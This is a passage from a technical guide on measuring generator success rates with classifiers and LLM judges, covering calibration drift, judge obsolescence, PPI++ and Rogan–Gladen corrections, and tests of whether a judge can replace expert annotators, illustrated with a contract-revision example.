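The share rarely changes alone. Easier contracts, for example, probably lead to fewer mistakes and different ones. Changed amounts and dates are a known weakness of the contract system. Suppose the classifier rejects 75% of ordinary bad rewrites but only 20% of those whose only error is a wrong amount or date. If the second type grows from a tenth of the bad rewrites to half, specificity falls from about 0.70 to 0.48, even though the classifier still rejects each type at the same rate. A correction that still used 0.70 would then put a generator with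 a true success rate of 60% at about 75%.

Text length can matter too. Perspective API, the toxicity scorer, scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note was missing from its documentation. If a developer had moved from short comments to long replies, most of the text would have gone unscored.

A change of standard is harder to notice because the reported fraction may not move. Suppose a new vendor rejects one in ten of the clauses that the old labels call acceptable, and the classifier accepts those clauses as often as the other acceptable ones. The true success rate falls from 60% to 54% and specificity from 0.70 to 0.62, but the classifier still accepts 67% of all clauses. Topollai and colleagues say their classifier reliably flags vendor-sensitive revisions for expert review, but they give no figures. Their classifier doesn't receive the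 vendor's name, so it must classify the same clause the same way for every vendor.

Developers also change the standard when they use a classifier built for another purpose. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgments of political incivility in congressional tweets. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

### From human writing to machine writing

A classifier trained on human writing can work well on machine text until a generator produces something people rarely write. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) examines how stories describe physical space. It uses two classifiers, one for English and one for German, to sort each sentence into one of five categories, such as space that a character moves through, space that conveys a mood, or no space at all. The researchers trained both classifiers on human fiction,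 then applied them to 8,000 stories by four language models.

To check the classifiers on machine text, two annotators labelled 600 sentences from the stories and settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifiers matched the final labels on 78.0% of the sentences, while the annotators had initially agreed with each other on 79.2%.

| Generator | English accuracy | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|
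| GPT 4.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 3.2 | 72.0% | 62.7% |

Each figure is based on only 75 sentences, but the 95% Wilson interval for Mistral's German (51% to 73%) is entirely below the one for GPT 4.1's German (76% to 92%). Mistral sometimes wrote ungrammatical or incoherent sentences that looked like descriptions of a place. The annotators labeled these "no space", but the classifiers had learned only from well-formed prose and tended to assign them a spatial category. The overall accuracy of 78% would not have revealed this problem. An acceptability classifier trained only on well-formed contract clauses could have the same weakness.

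The validation also shows how sampling can exaggerate a decline. On human text, the classifiers found 90% of the English "no space" sentences and 93% of the German ones, but they found only 59% in the sample of 600 machine-written sentences. The published figures imply that this sample contained 120 sentences for each category the classifiers assigned. The classifiers' own labels therefore determined which sentences the annotators saw, which is the verification bias described earlier. If the classifiers put half of all sentences in the "no space" category, weighting the sample accordingly would raise the 59% to about 85%. This calculated figure suggests a much smaller decline. The comparison between generators remains fair because the sample appears to have the same balance of categories for each one.

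### How trained judges age

A judge may also become less accurate as new generators improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by dividing nine language models into two groups. The four weaker models, representing older generators, solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single attempt. The five stronger models, representing newer generators, solved 42% to 50%.

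For each test, a judge saw a problem and two answers from the same generator, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. Singh and colleagues trained each of three base models in three ways, once on the weaker generators' answers and once on the stronger generators' answers, which gave nine judges for each set of answers. Their accuracy measure accounts for a judge's tendency to favor the first or second answer because of its position. The table gives the range of the differences in percentage points.

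| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older answers: newer answers minus older answers | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judges trained on newer answers minus judges trained on older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judges trained on newer answers minus judges trained on older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| All judges: unseen problems minus problems used in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

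Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. Retraining on newer answers always helped, by at most 2 points when the judges only imitated correct verdicts and by 4.0 to 7.6 points when training also contrasted correct verdicts with incorrect ones. The retrained judges lost little on older answers, and some improved.

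New problems caused the largest drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell in 17 of 18 cases when the problems were new as well as the answers. Memorising answers can't explain the difference, because the answers were new in both conditions. In contract revision, a new problem would correspond to a type of provision absent from the training data. A developer who tests a classifier only on familiar provisions could overestimate its accuracy on the next contract.

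Updating an existing judge was often nearly as good as training a new one. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on older answers and continued their training on newer ones. On newer answers, two of the three came within a point of a judge trained only on those answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

The simulated timeline only loosely follows release dates. Ministral 8B, one of the "older" generators, came out in October 2024, a month after two of the "newer" ones, so the study measures the effect of generator strength more than age. The judges also chose between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, so the results don't show how much sensitivity or specificity would change. They do suggest that a frozen classifier's error rates need to be remeasured whenever a clearly stronger generator arrives.

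### When the judge changes or disappears

Retraining a classifier fixes its trouble with text unlike its original training data, but scores from the old and new versions are no longer comparable. Jigsaw had a good reason to update Perspective API, since slurs and coded insults change over time, but its unannounced updates meant that scores from before and after them couldn't be compared.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* shows how quickly saved scores can distort a comparison. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, scored each model's outputs when the model was added and kept the result. The benchmark was less than six months old when Pozzobon and her co-authors rescored the saved outputs in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 of the 37 models, but this caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose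 from 35th to 23rd place as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Scores for recently added models had not changed, so the old ranking had favoured them.

A detoxification method called UDDIA had a similar problem. Its developers compared it with scores copied from an earlier paper. They reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. UDDIA's fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when it was rescored only months after publication. The other methods' scores had fallen too, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had before. A single conversion factor between old and new scores would not have corrected the comparison.

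A hosted judge can also become unavailable. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge answers as true or false. The judge agreed with human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers from models that had not contributed to its training data. This was good evidence that it could handle new generators of that period, and the paper describes the metric as "quick and reproducible". But the judge ran on Curie, an engine that OpenAI had taken down by February 2024. Other developers then trained a replacement on the open model LLaMA 2 7B. A replacement can make different mistakes, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original's.

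Such closures are now routine. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, GPT-4.1 nano had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will follow on 11 December. A newer copy of the list adds GPT-4.1 mini, which ends on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the GPT-4.1 mini closure only three months ahead. Fine-tuned versions end with their base model, so training a private judge on a hosted model doesn't protect against closure.

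Saving outputs reduces the problem, because a developer can rescore them with the new judge and compare all the generators on one scale. Pozzobon and her co-authors recommend publishing the outputs along with the date of scoring. Perspective API is closing, and Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a replacement with Perspective, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a new text.

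### Monitoring the classifier, the standard and the text

The easiest way for a developer to detect a changed classifier is to save a few hundred texts with their original scores as a fixed reference set and rescore them before every evaluation. If the classifier runs on the developer's own machines, the scores should match apart from tiny numerical differences, and a larger difference means some component has changed. A prompted judge may give different verdicts even when nothing has changed, so the developer should score the reference set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

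A set of 300 texts has a 95% chance of revealing an update that changes 1% of verdicts. Texts near the threshold are especially useful because their verdicts are the most likely to change. For public benchmarks, Pozzobon and her co-authors suggest rescoring such a set whenever a new model joins the benchmark, and rescoring every earlier model if the results have changed.

The same classifier will give the same texts the same scores, so rescoring the reference set can't detect a new kind of text or a new standard. Experts have to check for those changes. The developer can mix some previously labelled clauses, unmarked, into each new batch that the experts review. If the experts now reject many clauses they used to accept, the standard has probably changed. They should also label a random sample of outputs from each new generator so that the developer can re-estimate Se and Sp.

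### Testing whether the old calibration still holds

With few new labels, separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity will be imprecise. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a simpler test of whether the old calibration still predicts the new generator's average quality. The test first uses existing labels to learn a function f that converts a judge's score s into the expected expert label. The paper fits f by isotonic regression, so f never decreases as s rises. The function can also account for the output's length, since judges often favour long answers.

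The experts then label m outputs from the new generator, and the developer calculates the mean residual:

mean residual = average of [y − f(s)] over the m outputs

Here y is the expert's label. If the interval around the mean residual includes zero, the generator passes and the developer can keep using f. If it excludes zero, Landesberg and Narayan advise either recalibrating with labels from that generator or reporting no absolute success rate for it. They recommend about 50 to 200 labels per generator.

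When the classifier only accepts or rejects text, f has two values. In the contract study's 430 revisions, 86% of the clauses the classifier accepted were labelled acceptable, as were 19% of those it rejected, so f is 0.86 for an accepted clause and 0.19 for a rejected one.

Landesberg and Narayan tried the test on responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They calibrated GPT-4.1 nano as the judge on responses from LLaMA 3.3 70B, then tested the calibration on four other configurations:

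| New generator | Result |
|---|---|
| The same model with a different random seed | Pass |
| The same model with a different system prompt | Pass |
| The larger LLaMA 3.1 405B | Pass |
| A system designed to give poor, confusing answers | Fail, mean residual −0.31 |

The scale runs from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge greatly overrated the deliberately poor answers. However, the "expert" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests whether one model's scores can predict another's, and lawyers or doctors might disagree with both. The deliberately poor answers were also an extreme case. In a more realistic failure, from a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065 on average.

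Calibration improved uncertainty estimates more than rankings. In the main experiment, 95% intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 runs. Calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time, provided that the researchers refitted f in every bootstrap sample and added a correction based on the residuals. Raw scores ordered 90.9% of generator pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores that accounted for length. With 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 labels on 5% of them, these calibrated scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

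### Matching the test to the correction

A generator can fail the test even when the classifier's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the contract classifier keeps its sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.70, but a new generator writes acceptable clauses 90% of the time. The classifier accepts 86% of its clauses, and f predicts a success rate of only 76%. This prediction is 14 points too low because f depends on the share of acceptable clauses in the calibration data, which was 67%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct rate of 90%.

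Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this weakness in a separate experiment on human preferences between pairs of answers. When the calibration and test data had the same share of positive labels, their method had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen, partly because their method uses the full score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They then changed the share to 30% or 70% in the calibration data and kept it at about 51% in the test data. The bias of their method grew to 0.14 in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's stayed below 0.007 on average.

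A developer who plans to use the Rogan–Gladen correction should therefore test it by comparing its estimate with the experts' acceptance rate on the same outputs. Suppose experts label 100 random rewrites from a new generator. The classifier accepts 82, of which 63 are good, and rejects 18, of which 5 are good. With the old error rates, the corrected success rate is 84%, but the experts accepted only 68%. The 16-point difference has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so the old error rates don't fit the new generator's rewrites. This is probably because the classifier rejected only 13 of the 32 bad rewrites, a specificity of 0.41.

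On the same 100 rewrites, f would predict 74%. This is 6 points too high, but the margin is more than 8 points, so the generator would pass Landesberg and Narayan's test despite the large fall in specificity. Their test checks whether f gives the right average, so a generator can pass it even when the individual error rates have changed.

Passing the check with few labels is weak evidence in any case. If the contract classifier's accuracy were unchanged, the mean residual would have a margin of about ±10 points with 50 labels and ±5 with 200, even ignoring the uncertainty in f. A calibration error of several points could easily go unnoticed, and the interval for the final estimate would not account for it. That matters when two generators differ by only a few points. Li's coding-agent results, described earlier, show how badly reused error rates can distort such comparisons.

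Instead of relying on the test, the developer can put the new labels into a PPI++ estimate, which doesn't need the old calibration. The test is more useful when a team has many generators to screen and can't get precise estimates for all of them. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so Landesberg and Narayan required stronger evidence before failing any of their four generators, using a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5%.

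An average can also hide errors that cancel. A classifier might overrate payment clauses and underrate insurance clauses, so the generator passes overall even though both sets of scores are wrong. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals within bands of the judge's score and within important subgroups. They also warn against using f for scores outside the range in the calibration data, because there are no labels there to fit it to. For a system in continuous use, they advise repeating the test periodically on new labels, because the relation between scores and expert verdicts can drift even if the generator stays the same.

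## Deciding whether the classifier can replace expert labels

Nearly every method for correcting or checking a classifier's score needs some new expert labels. A developer could instead skip the classifier, have experts judge a random sample of the generator's outputs, and report the share they accept. For estimating a success rate, the classifier is therefore worth using only if it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of expert labels. Some developers also want the classifier to replace an annotator, which requires a different kind of test.

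### Calibrating the classifier or labelling outputs directly

If experts label m random outputs, the variance of their acceptance rate is θ(1 − θ)/m. The developer could instead use the m labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to a very large number of classifier verdicts. Choi and colleagues compare the two options with a label-efficiency ratio, which is the number of labels that direct labelling needs divided by the number that calibration needs for the same precision:

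efficiency = θ(1 − θ) × J² / [θ√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − θ)√(Sp(1 − Sp))]²

Calibration saves labels only if the ratio is above 1. For the contract classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.92, a specificity of 0.70 and a true success rate of 84%, it is

0.134 × 0.384 / 0.301² ≈ 0.57

A label used for calibration is therefore equivalent to 0.57 of a label used to judge outputs directly, so matching 100 direct labels would take about 176 calibration labels. These figures and the later ones for the contract classifier are calculations that do not appear in the paper by Topollai and colleagues.

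Even 0.57 is slightly too high, because the formula assumes the best possible split between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, which is hard to arrange in practice. With a plain random sample, the efficiency is 0.54.

Choi and colleagues calculated the ratio for eight language models that judged one another's answers, which gives 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The ratio exceeded 1 for six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

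Verdicts from a hosted model also cost money. Let A be the bracketed term in the formula, squared and divided by J², and let D be p(1 − p)/J². If a verdict costs c and an expert label costs C, calibration is the cheaper option when

(√A + √(D × c/C))² < θ(1 − θ)

This condition does not include the required precision, so the same option is cheaper whether the estimate needs to be rough or precise. At October 2026 prices, GPT-5.5's verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B paid off once a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the other five successful pairs, the break-even price ranged from $0.34 to $21.55. For the remaining 50 pairs, the verdicts would not pay off at any label price. The same is true of the contract classifier, even if its verdicts were free, because its A (0.24) is greater than θ(1 − θ) (0.13).

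Lee and colleagues made the same comparison and worked out the conditions under which calibration does better. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854, which means J must be above about 0.71. Even then, calibration does better only for success rates in a range around 50%, and the range widens as the judge improves. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested met these conditions, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between pairs of answers, GPT-4.1-mini did meet them. The same judge can meet the conditions on one task and not on another, so results published for other tasks are a poor substitute for measuring the judge on the task at hand.

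### Why PPI++ gets more from the same labels

These results are about the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ does considerably better with new labels. Its efficiency, given unlimited classifier verdicts, is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdict and the classifier's. At a true success rate of 84%, the contract classifier's ρ is 0.59, so the efficiency is 1.54. The table shows what 200 lawyer labels on a random sample of the generator's rewrites would buy.

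| Use of the 200 labels | Efficiency | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Report the lawyers' acceptance rate | 1 | ±5.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.54 | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 1.54 | ±4.1 points |

The last two efficiencies differ by exactly 1 because, with randomly drawn labels, the Rogan–Gladen efficiency is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which is always 1 less than that of PPI++. Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to estimate how often the classifier errs, and does not use the number of rewrites the lawyers accepted (say, 168 of 200). PPI++ starts from that count and adds information from the classifier's other verdicts. In large samples, the errors in the lawyers' count and the corrected classifier score are uncorrelated, so their precisions add up, with 1 coming from the count and 0.54 from the score.

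Rogan–Gladen with new labels therefore beats direct labelling only if ρ² is above 0.5. PPI++ with a reasonable number of labels should rarely do worse than direct labelling. Even with Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5, which have a Rogan–Gladen ratio of 0.25, PPI++ could reduce the number of labels needed by up to about 20%.

The contract figure of 1.54 is still optimistic in two ways. If the team had only 1,000 rewrites in total, including the 200 labelled ones, the figure would fall to 1.39. It also assumes that training on the classifier's score didn't change the classifier's error rates. If specificity had dropped to 0.40, the reported 81.9% would correspond to a true success rate of about 68%, and the efficiency would be 1.18, so the classifier would save only about 30 of 200 labels.

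### A limit on what any correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased statistical correction of the judge's scores can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, randomly drawn expert labels, and methods that use only the verdicts and not the content of the texts. "No more accurate" means here that the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than θ, the share the generator gets right. Anyone evaluating a new model that may be better than every available judge is usually in this position.

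In the proof, Dorner and colleagues first used the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method in this class can beat PPI++ with the best weight. The largest possible saving is therefore a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They then found that a judge's ρ² never exceeds 0.5 when its agreement with the experts is at most θ.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good and the judge agrees with the experts on 90, so it makes ten mistakes. Those mistakes do the least harm if the judge rejects all ten bad outputs and ten good ones. Every accepted output is then good, and half of the 20 rejected outputs are good. The variance that remains is five-ninths of the original, so the judge multiplies the effective number of expert labels by 9/5, or 1.8. As θ and the judge's agreement rise together towards 100%, this factor approaches 2 but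 never reaches it.

Real judges usually do worse than this ideal. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving factor for models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbot answers. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the far weaker LLaMA 2 7B on MMLU, and it was often well below 2 even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged.

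Agreement alone is a poor guide to how many expert labels a judge can save, because a judge can agree with the experts 90% of the time and still save none. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the typical judge of programming feedback was about 91% accurate but would have a ρ² of only 0.06, so 100 expert labels combined with its verdicts would be worth 106 expert labels alone.

Youden's J gives a better quick check. Dorner and colleagues show that, for any judge better than chance,

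4θ(1 − θ) × J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J

A classifier with a J of 0.2 can make a set of expert labels worth at most 1.25 times as many labels. In the experiments, the true value was usually much closer to the lower end of the range than to the upper end.

The limit of 2 does not strictly apply to the best contract generator, because the classifier would agree with the labels 88% of the time, slightly more often than the generator succeeds (84%). A looser version of the theorem gives a limit of about 2.8, still far above the actual 1.54. If the generator's success rate rose above about 90%, the limit of 2 would apply.

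There are two legitimate ways to do better. The first is to use the classifier's probability in PPI++ instead of its verdict, because the probability carries more information. The developer must first rescale the probability against the expert labels. On MMLU, replacing Llama 3.1 405B's verdicts with its probabilities improved the saving for every model, though the saving stayed below 2 for the strongest ones. The second is to find a task where judging is much easier than generating, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Contract revision may be easier to judge than to do well, but the contract team had very few expert labels to train on.

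### When the labels already exist

The comparison so far has assumed that every label is new, but the contract team already had 430 labelled revisions, which it could reuse at no extra cost. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates on the trained generator's rewrites as on those revisions, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 84% has a margin of just under 5 points. Getting the same margin by direct labelling would take about 236 lawyer verdicts. The team could also reuse the labels for later generators.

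Lee and colleagues argue that a team normally pays for one calibration set in advance and keeps it, while new outputs arrive in batches with different success rates. As explained earlier, Rogan–Gladen is the right correction for such labels. Its efficiency of 0.54 is not a reason to reject it when the alternative is to discard the old labels.

But someone has to check that the error rates still hold, which requires new labels. Suppose lawyers label 100 of the new generator's rewrites. Those labels alone give a margin of about ±7 points, or ±6 with PPI++. If the error rates appear unchanged, the developer could combine the new labels with the old calibration and get roughly ±4. But a check this small can easily miss a change in the error rates, so the wider PPI++ interval is safer for a published figure.

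### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Efficiency describes how many labels are needed to estimate an average. A team that wants the classifier to label individual outputs, for instance to build a training set, needs to know whether its labels are as good as a person's. The classifier's accuracy against a majority vote isn't enough to show this, because a human annotator would also score below 100%.

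Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a direct comparison between the judge and human annotators in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The developer excludes one annotator and calculates, for each item, the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the excluded annotator. The developer then calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the excluded annotator did at least as well as the judge.

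The developer then runs a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is higher than the annotator's figure minus ε, an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The developer repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if the corrected result is significant for at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three lawyers label 100 clauses, and one is set aside for comparison with the classifier. The classifier matches the other two lawyers better on 10 clauses, the third lawyer matches them better on 14, and the remaining 76 are ties. Counting ties for both, the classifier does at least as well on 86% of clauses and the third lawyer on 90%. With an allowance of 0.15, the classifier wins against this lawyer (p = 0.014, before correcting for multiple tests). With an allowance of 0.10, it does not (p = 0.11). The developer should therefore fix the allowance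 before seeing any labels.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one technique. This is encouraging for replacing expert labels, but it is little evidence that a model a developer has already chosen would pass.

The test needs the same annotators to label every item, which is often impractical. Busy lawyers might each have time to label only a few dozen clauses, and many public datasets don't record who labelled what. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test without this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but any annotators can supply them.

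The procedure resamples the data many times. In each round, the developer draws items at random with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected agreement measure described earlier. The developer then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge may lower agreement by a small margin, set by default at 10% of the human disagreement:

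margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays within the margin in at least about 95% of rounds.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning prompts, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, or 35%. When each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95, or 47%. The higher figure is probably somewhat too high, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a judge extra chances to pass by luck.

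Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. Every text judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about persuasion. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. In simulations with known answers, a judge that made fewer errors than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A judge that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time.

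One real dataset, a collection of small photographs that people had sorted into categories, also had reliable answers to check against. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### What a pass leaves open

A classifier can pass either test and still give a badly wrong success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 clauses are acceptable. Each of three lawyers wrongly rejects six good clauses and wrongly accepts six bad ones, so each accepts 60. The classifier accepts all the good clauses and ten of the bad ones. It makes ten mistakes to each lawyer's twelve, and if everyone's mistakes are independent, it also agrees with any given lawyer slightly more often than the lawyers agree with one another. With enough clauses, it would pass both tests. But its labels give a success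 rate of 70% instead of 60%, because all its mistakes are bad clauses it accepted.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the experts on a share r of the outputs can misstate the success rate by up to 1 − r. At 90% agreement, a generator with a reported fraction p of 80% could have a true success rate anywhere from 70% to 90%. Passing a replacement test does not narrow that range, so the developer still has to correct p.

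The tests also treat the human annotators' labels as the standard. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect an error that the judge shares with the annotators. If all three lawyers overlook an outdated insurance requirement and the classifier does too, its agreement with them will count in its favor.

Passing the test is almost meaningless when human agreement is low, because the permitted margin grows with disagreement. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2.

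A judge can also pass the test against the whole pool of annotators but fail it against some groups within the pool. On DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed with their best prompts. When Omar and colleagues required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed, and the other three all failed in the Latinx group. A contract team could run the test separately for insurance lawyers and procurement lawyers if at least three of each had labelled every clause.

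### How judges compare with experts

Evidence from expert fields suggests that a judge can match a second expert and still save relatively few labels. On PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.605. Kappa equals the correlation ρ when two graders approve equally often. GPT-4.1's ρ² would then be about 0.37, so each expert label used with the judge would be as informative as about 1.6 labels used alone. This judge looks excellent by the standard of the replacement tests, but a developer would still need nearly two-thirds as many expert labels to estimate the pass rate as precisely as without it.

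Expert labels are harder to replace when the experts agree strongly. The human alpha on Flickr8k-Expert, a set of expert ratings of image captions, was 0.87, so the permitted loss was 0.013. The best judge lowered alpha to 0.85, so no judge passed. On a dataset about loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, and even the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

Neither test has a published result for the contract classifier, and the team could not have run either test on its data, because the labels came from tracked edits and not from several lawyers reading the same clauses. The newer test would need about 300 labels, three on each of 100 rewrites. If the lawyers instead labelled 300 different rewrites once each, the team would know the generator's success rate to within about 4 points without using the classifier. A replacement test is therefore worth running mainly when the classifier will keep labelling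 individual texts for a long time.

### Choosing by use

How much expert labelling a developer needs depends on what the score is for. The least demanding use is filtering rewrites that a lawyer will read anyway. Suppose 60% of a generator's rewrites are acceptable. To find 100 acceptable ones, lawyers would have to read about 167 unfiltered rewrites, but only about 122 that the contract classifier had accepted. The generator would have to write about 181, because the classifier rejects 8% of the acceptable ones. For this use, the developer doesn't need to estimate θ, only to have lawyers label a sample of accepted and rejected rewrites and confirm that the accepted ones are clearly better. If accepted rewrites will be released without a lawyer reading them, the much stricter requirements for approving releases apply.

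The raw reported fraction is usually good enough as an alarm for tracking week-to-week development. A sudden fall is worth investigating whatever its cause. A rise is weaker evidence, especially if the developer has been using the same score to choose prompts or train the generator. In Li's study of coding agents, raw scores misstated the change between successive versions by 3.8 points on average, so a developer should not act on a smaller change without expert labels. A sensible routine is to have experts label 50 to 100 outputs at each major version and to ignore small changes in between.

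Ranking systems is hard because a judge can be lenient towards one system and strict towards another. Even if the judge agrees with experts on 90% of each system's outputs, it could overstate one system's rate by 10 points and understate the other's by 10, so the right order is guaranteed only when the true rates differ by more than 20 points. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case on yes-or-no questions, in which the judge marks an answer as right if it matches its own. Suppose every competing system correctly answers all the questions that the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best system comes last. It is reasonable to use the classifier to discard systems that are far behind. For the finalists, experts should label each system's outputs on the same prompts, and PPI++ can then combine those labels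 with the classifier's verdicts.

A generator's published success rate should be based on expert labels for a random sample of its own outputs. If the true rate is near 84%, a margin of ±5 points requires about 207 expert labels, or about 134 if the developer uses PPI++ with a classifier as good as the contract team's. A margin of ±3 points requires about 574 labels, or about 372 with PPI++ and the same quality of classifier. If the only expert labels come from an earlier generator, the developer can publish a Rogan–Gladen estimate but should say that it assumes the classifier's error rates are the same for both generators. With no expert labels, the developer should report the figure only as the classifier's acceptance rate.

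Approving a high-stakes release requires the most evidence, because an average success rate counts a clumsy phrase and an unlimited liability as one failure each. The developer should set separate limits for serious failures before testing, then have experts label outputs from the exact version it will release. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of clauses contain a serious failure, the experts would need to check about 300 random clauses and find none. The classifier can't reduce that number unless the developer knows how often it catches serious failures in particular, and measuring that would take many examples of them. Lawyers can still use the classifier to find dangerous clauses sooner by first reading the clauses it rejects, as long as they also read a random sample of those it accepts. Where a single bad clause could cost more than the whole review, a lawyer should read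 every clause before anyone signs, however high the measured success rate.
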